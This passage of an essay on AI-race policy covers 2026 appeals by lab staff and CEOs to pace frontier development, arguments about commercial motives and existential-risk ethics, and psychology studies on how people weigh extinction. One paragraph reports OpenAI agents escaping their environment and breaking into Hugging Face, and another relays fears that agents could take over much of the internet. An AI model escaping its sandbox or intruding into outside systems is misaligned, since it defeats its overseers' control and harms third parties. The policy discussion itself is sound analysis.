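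In March 2024, Musk put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10 to 20% and said that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. That is a reason to build AI rather than never build it, but not to hurry. At odds this high, the choice of moral view matters less. If ten years of work would remove the danger, waiting would be worthwhile even for someone who counted only people alive today.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

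On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, which showed that the government could stop individual models.

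The request became more urgent that summer, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the environment where they were supposed to work and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

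In September Amodei went further than the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons to slow down now: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and he feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
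3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers now had capable systems to study. He argued that they could have done little with that time in 2023. This is close to Bostrom's view that a late pause is worth more than an early one.

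Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Musk's support was surprising because, according to Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026), he had told employees only weeks earlier that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first.

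In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and a possible government power to block training or releases. Such a wait would capture some of the rapid early progress Bostrom expects, but little of the slower progress afterwards.

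*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day at the start of December. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. In 2023, Andreessen made the same accusation against advocates of AI regulation.

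In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, as Constantin reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, to a government body that approves models. Liability could work well for ordinary accidents, but it works badly for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the deaths of a billion people and nobody would be left to sue after extinction.

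### Belief, rivalry and money

Commercial motives may partly explain these appeals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules can benefit either the leader or its challengers, depending on which they hold back, so almost any company's support for them could be self-interested. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators and OpenAI's partial pause are better evidence of real concern, because both companies acted before their rivals had promised to do the same.

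Safety research is also harder to interpret as evidence of concern about risk when it makes commercial sense. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that nearly all technical alignment work also serves AI companies' business, since customers want systems that do as they ask. Nielsen attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined any further involvement, partly because he feared the long-run effects might be terrible. Giving up such a career is stronger evidence that someone believes in the risk than a safety budget that also helps sell the product.

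Rivalry probably explains more than either money or visions of the cosmos. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory could risk stopping alone. Given this rivalry, Musk's remark to his employees makes more sense than Landymore allows. If someone is going to build an uncontrollable AI anyway, its builder might at least influence what it is like at the start. But Musk gave no reason to think his version would be safer, and his entry puts pressure on everyone else to move faster.

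The total view would lead to a different choice. Suppose that four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If one company closes and nobody takes its place, the risk falls to 14.3%. For someone who cares about a billion-year future, that reduction of four percentage points matters far more than the loss of a company. A leader with that view could justify staying open only by arguing that closing would make the other companies more dangerous. Amodei does argue that a careful company can get its rivals to adopt better practices, and thinks this works best if the company is ahead of them. He may be right, but the same argument would justify continuing at almost any level of danger.

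Belief in a cosmic future therefore does little to explain who wants to build AI quickly. Yudkowsky and Verdon share much of that belief but want opposite policies, while Torres rejects it and wants a moratorium. People's estimates of the odds of catastrophe explain their demands much better, and rivalry explains why companies keep building AI even when their leaders fear it. Amodei opens his September essay with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and the dangers he describes are also near-term. Belief in a cosmic future may still have mattered earlier, by persuading some of the founders to work on AI before the race began.

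### How people weigh extinction and large numbers

Psychologists have found that most people don't naturally think about extinction as longtermists do. In "The Psychology of Existential Risk" (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked extinction worst. But only 23% of one American group thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. It must be greater if most of the loss from extinction lies in the future.

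The answers varied considerably with how the scenario was described. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, 47% thought that the last step was worse. About half did when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% did when told that the survivors would go on to build a utopia. People seem to think first of the immediate deaths, but many care about the distant future when reminded of it, especially if it will be good.

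They also seem to reject the strict person-affecting view. In "Population Ethical Intuitions" (2022), Caviola and three colleagues found that participants generally thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This supports Häggström's complaint that Bostrom's model leaves out things that ordinary people value, but neither study measured how much risk people would accept for a longer life. Häggström predicts that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of extinction in order to live to 1,000. This is plausible but untested.

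Very large numbers have little effect on people. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People also respond to the proportion of lives saved rather than the number. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

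Longtermists can reasonably call this a bias, since each bird or patient matters as much in a large group as in a small one. But because of this bias, few people probably feel the difference between Bostrom's 10²³ lives and his 10³⁸, and neither number is likely to move them much more than a billion would. A leader may sincerely believe in trillions of future people and still decide how fast to build AI based on what competitors have recently released.
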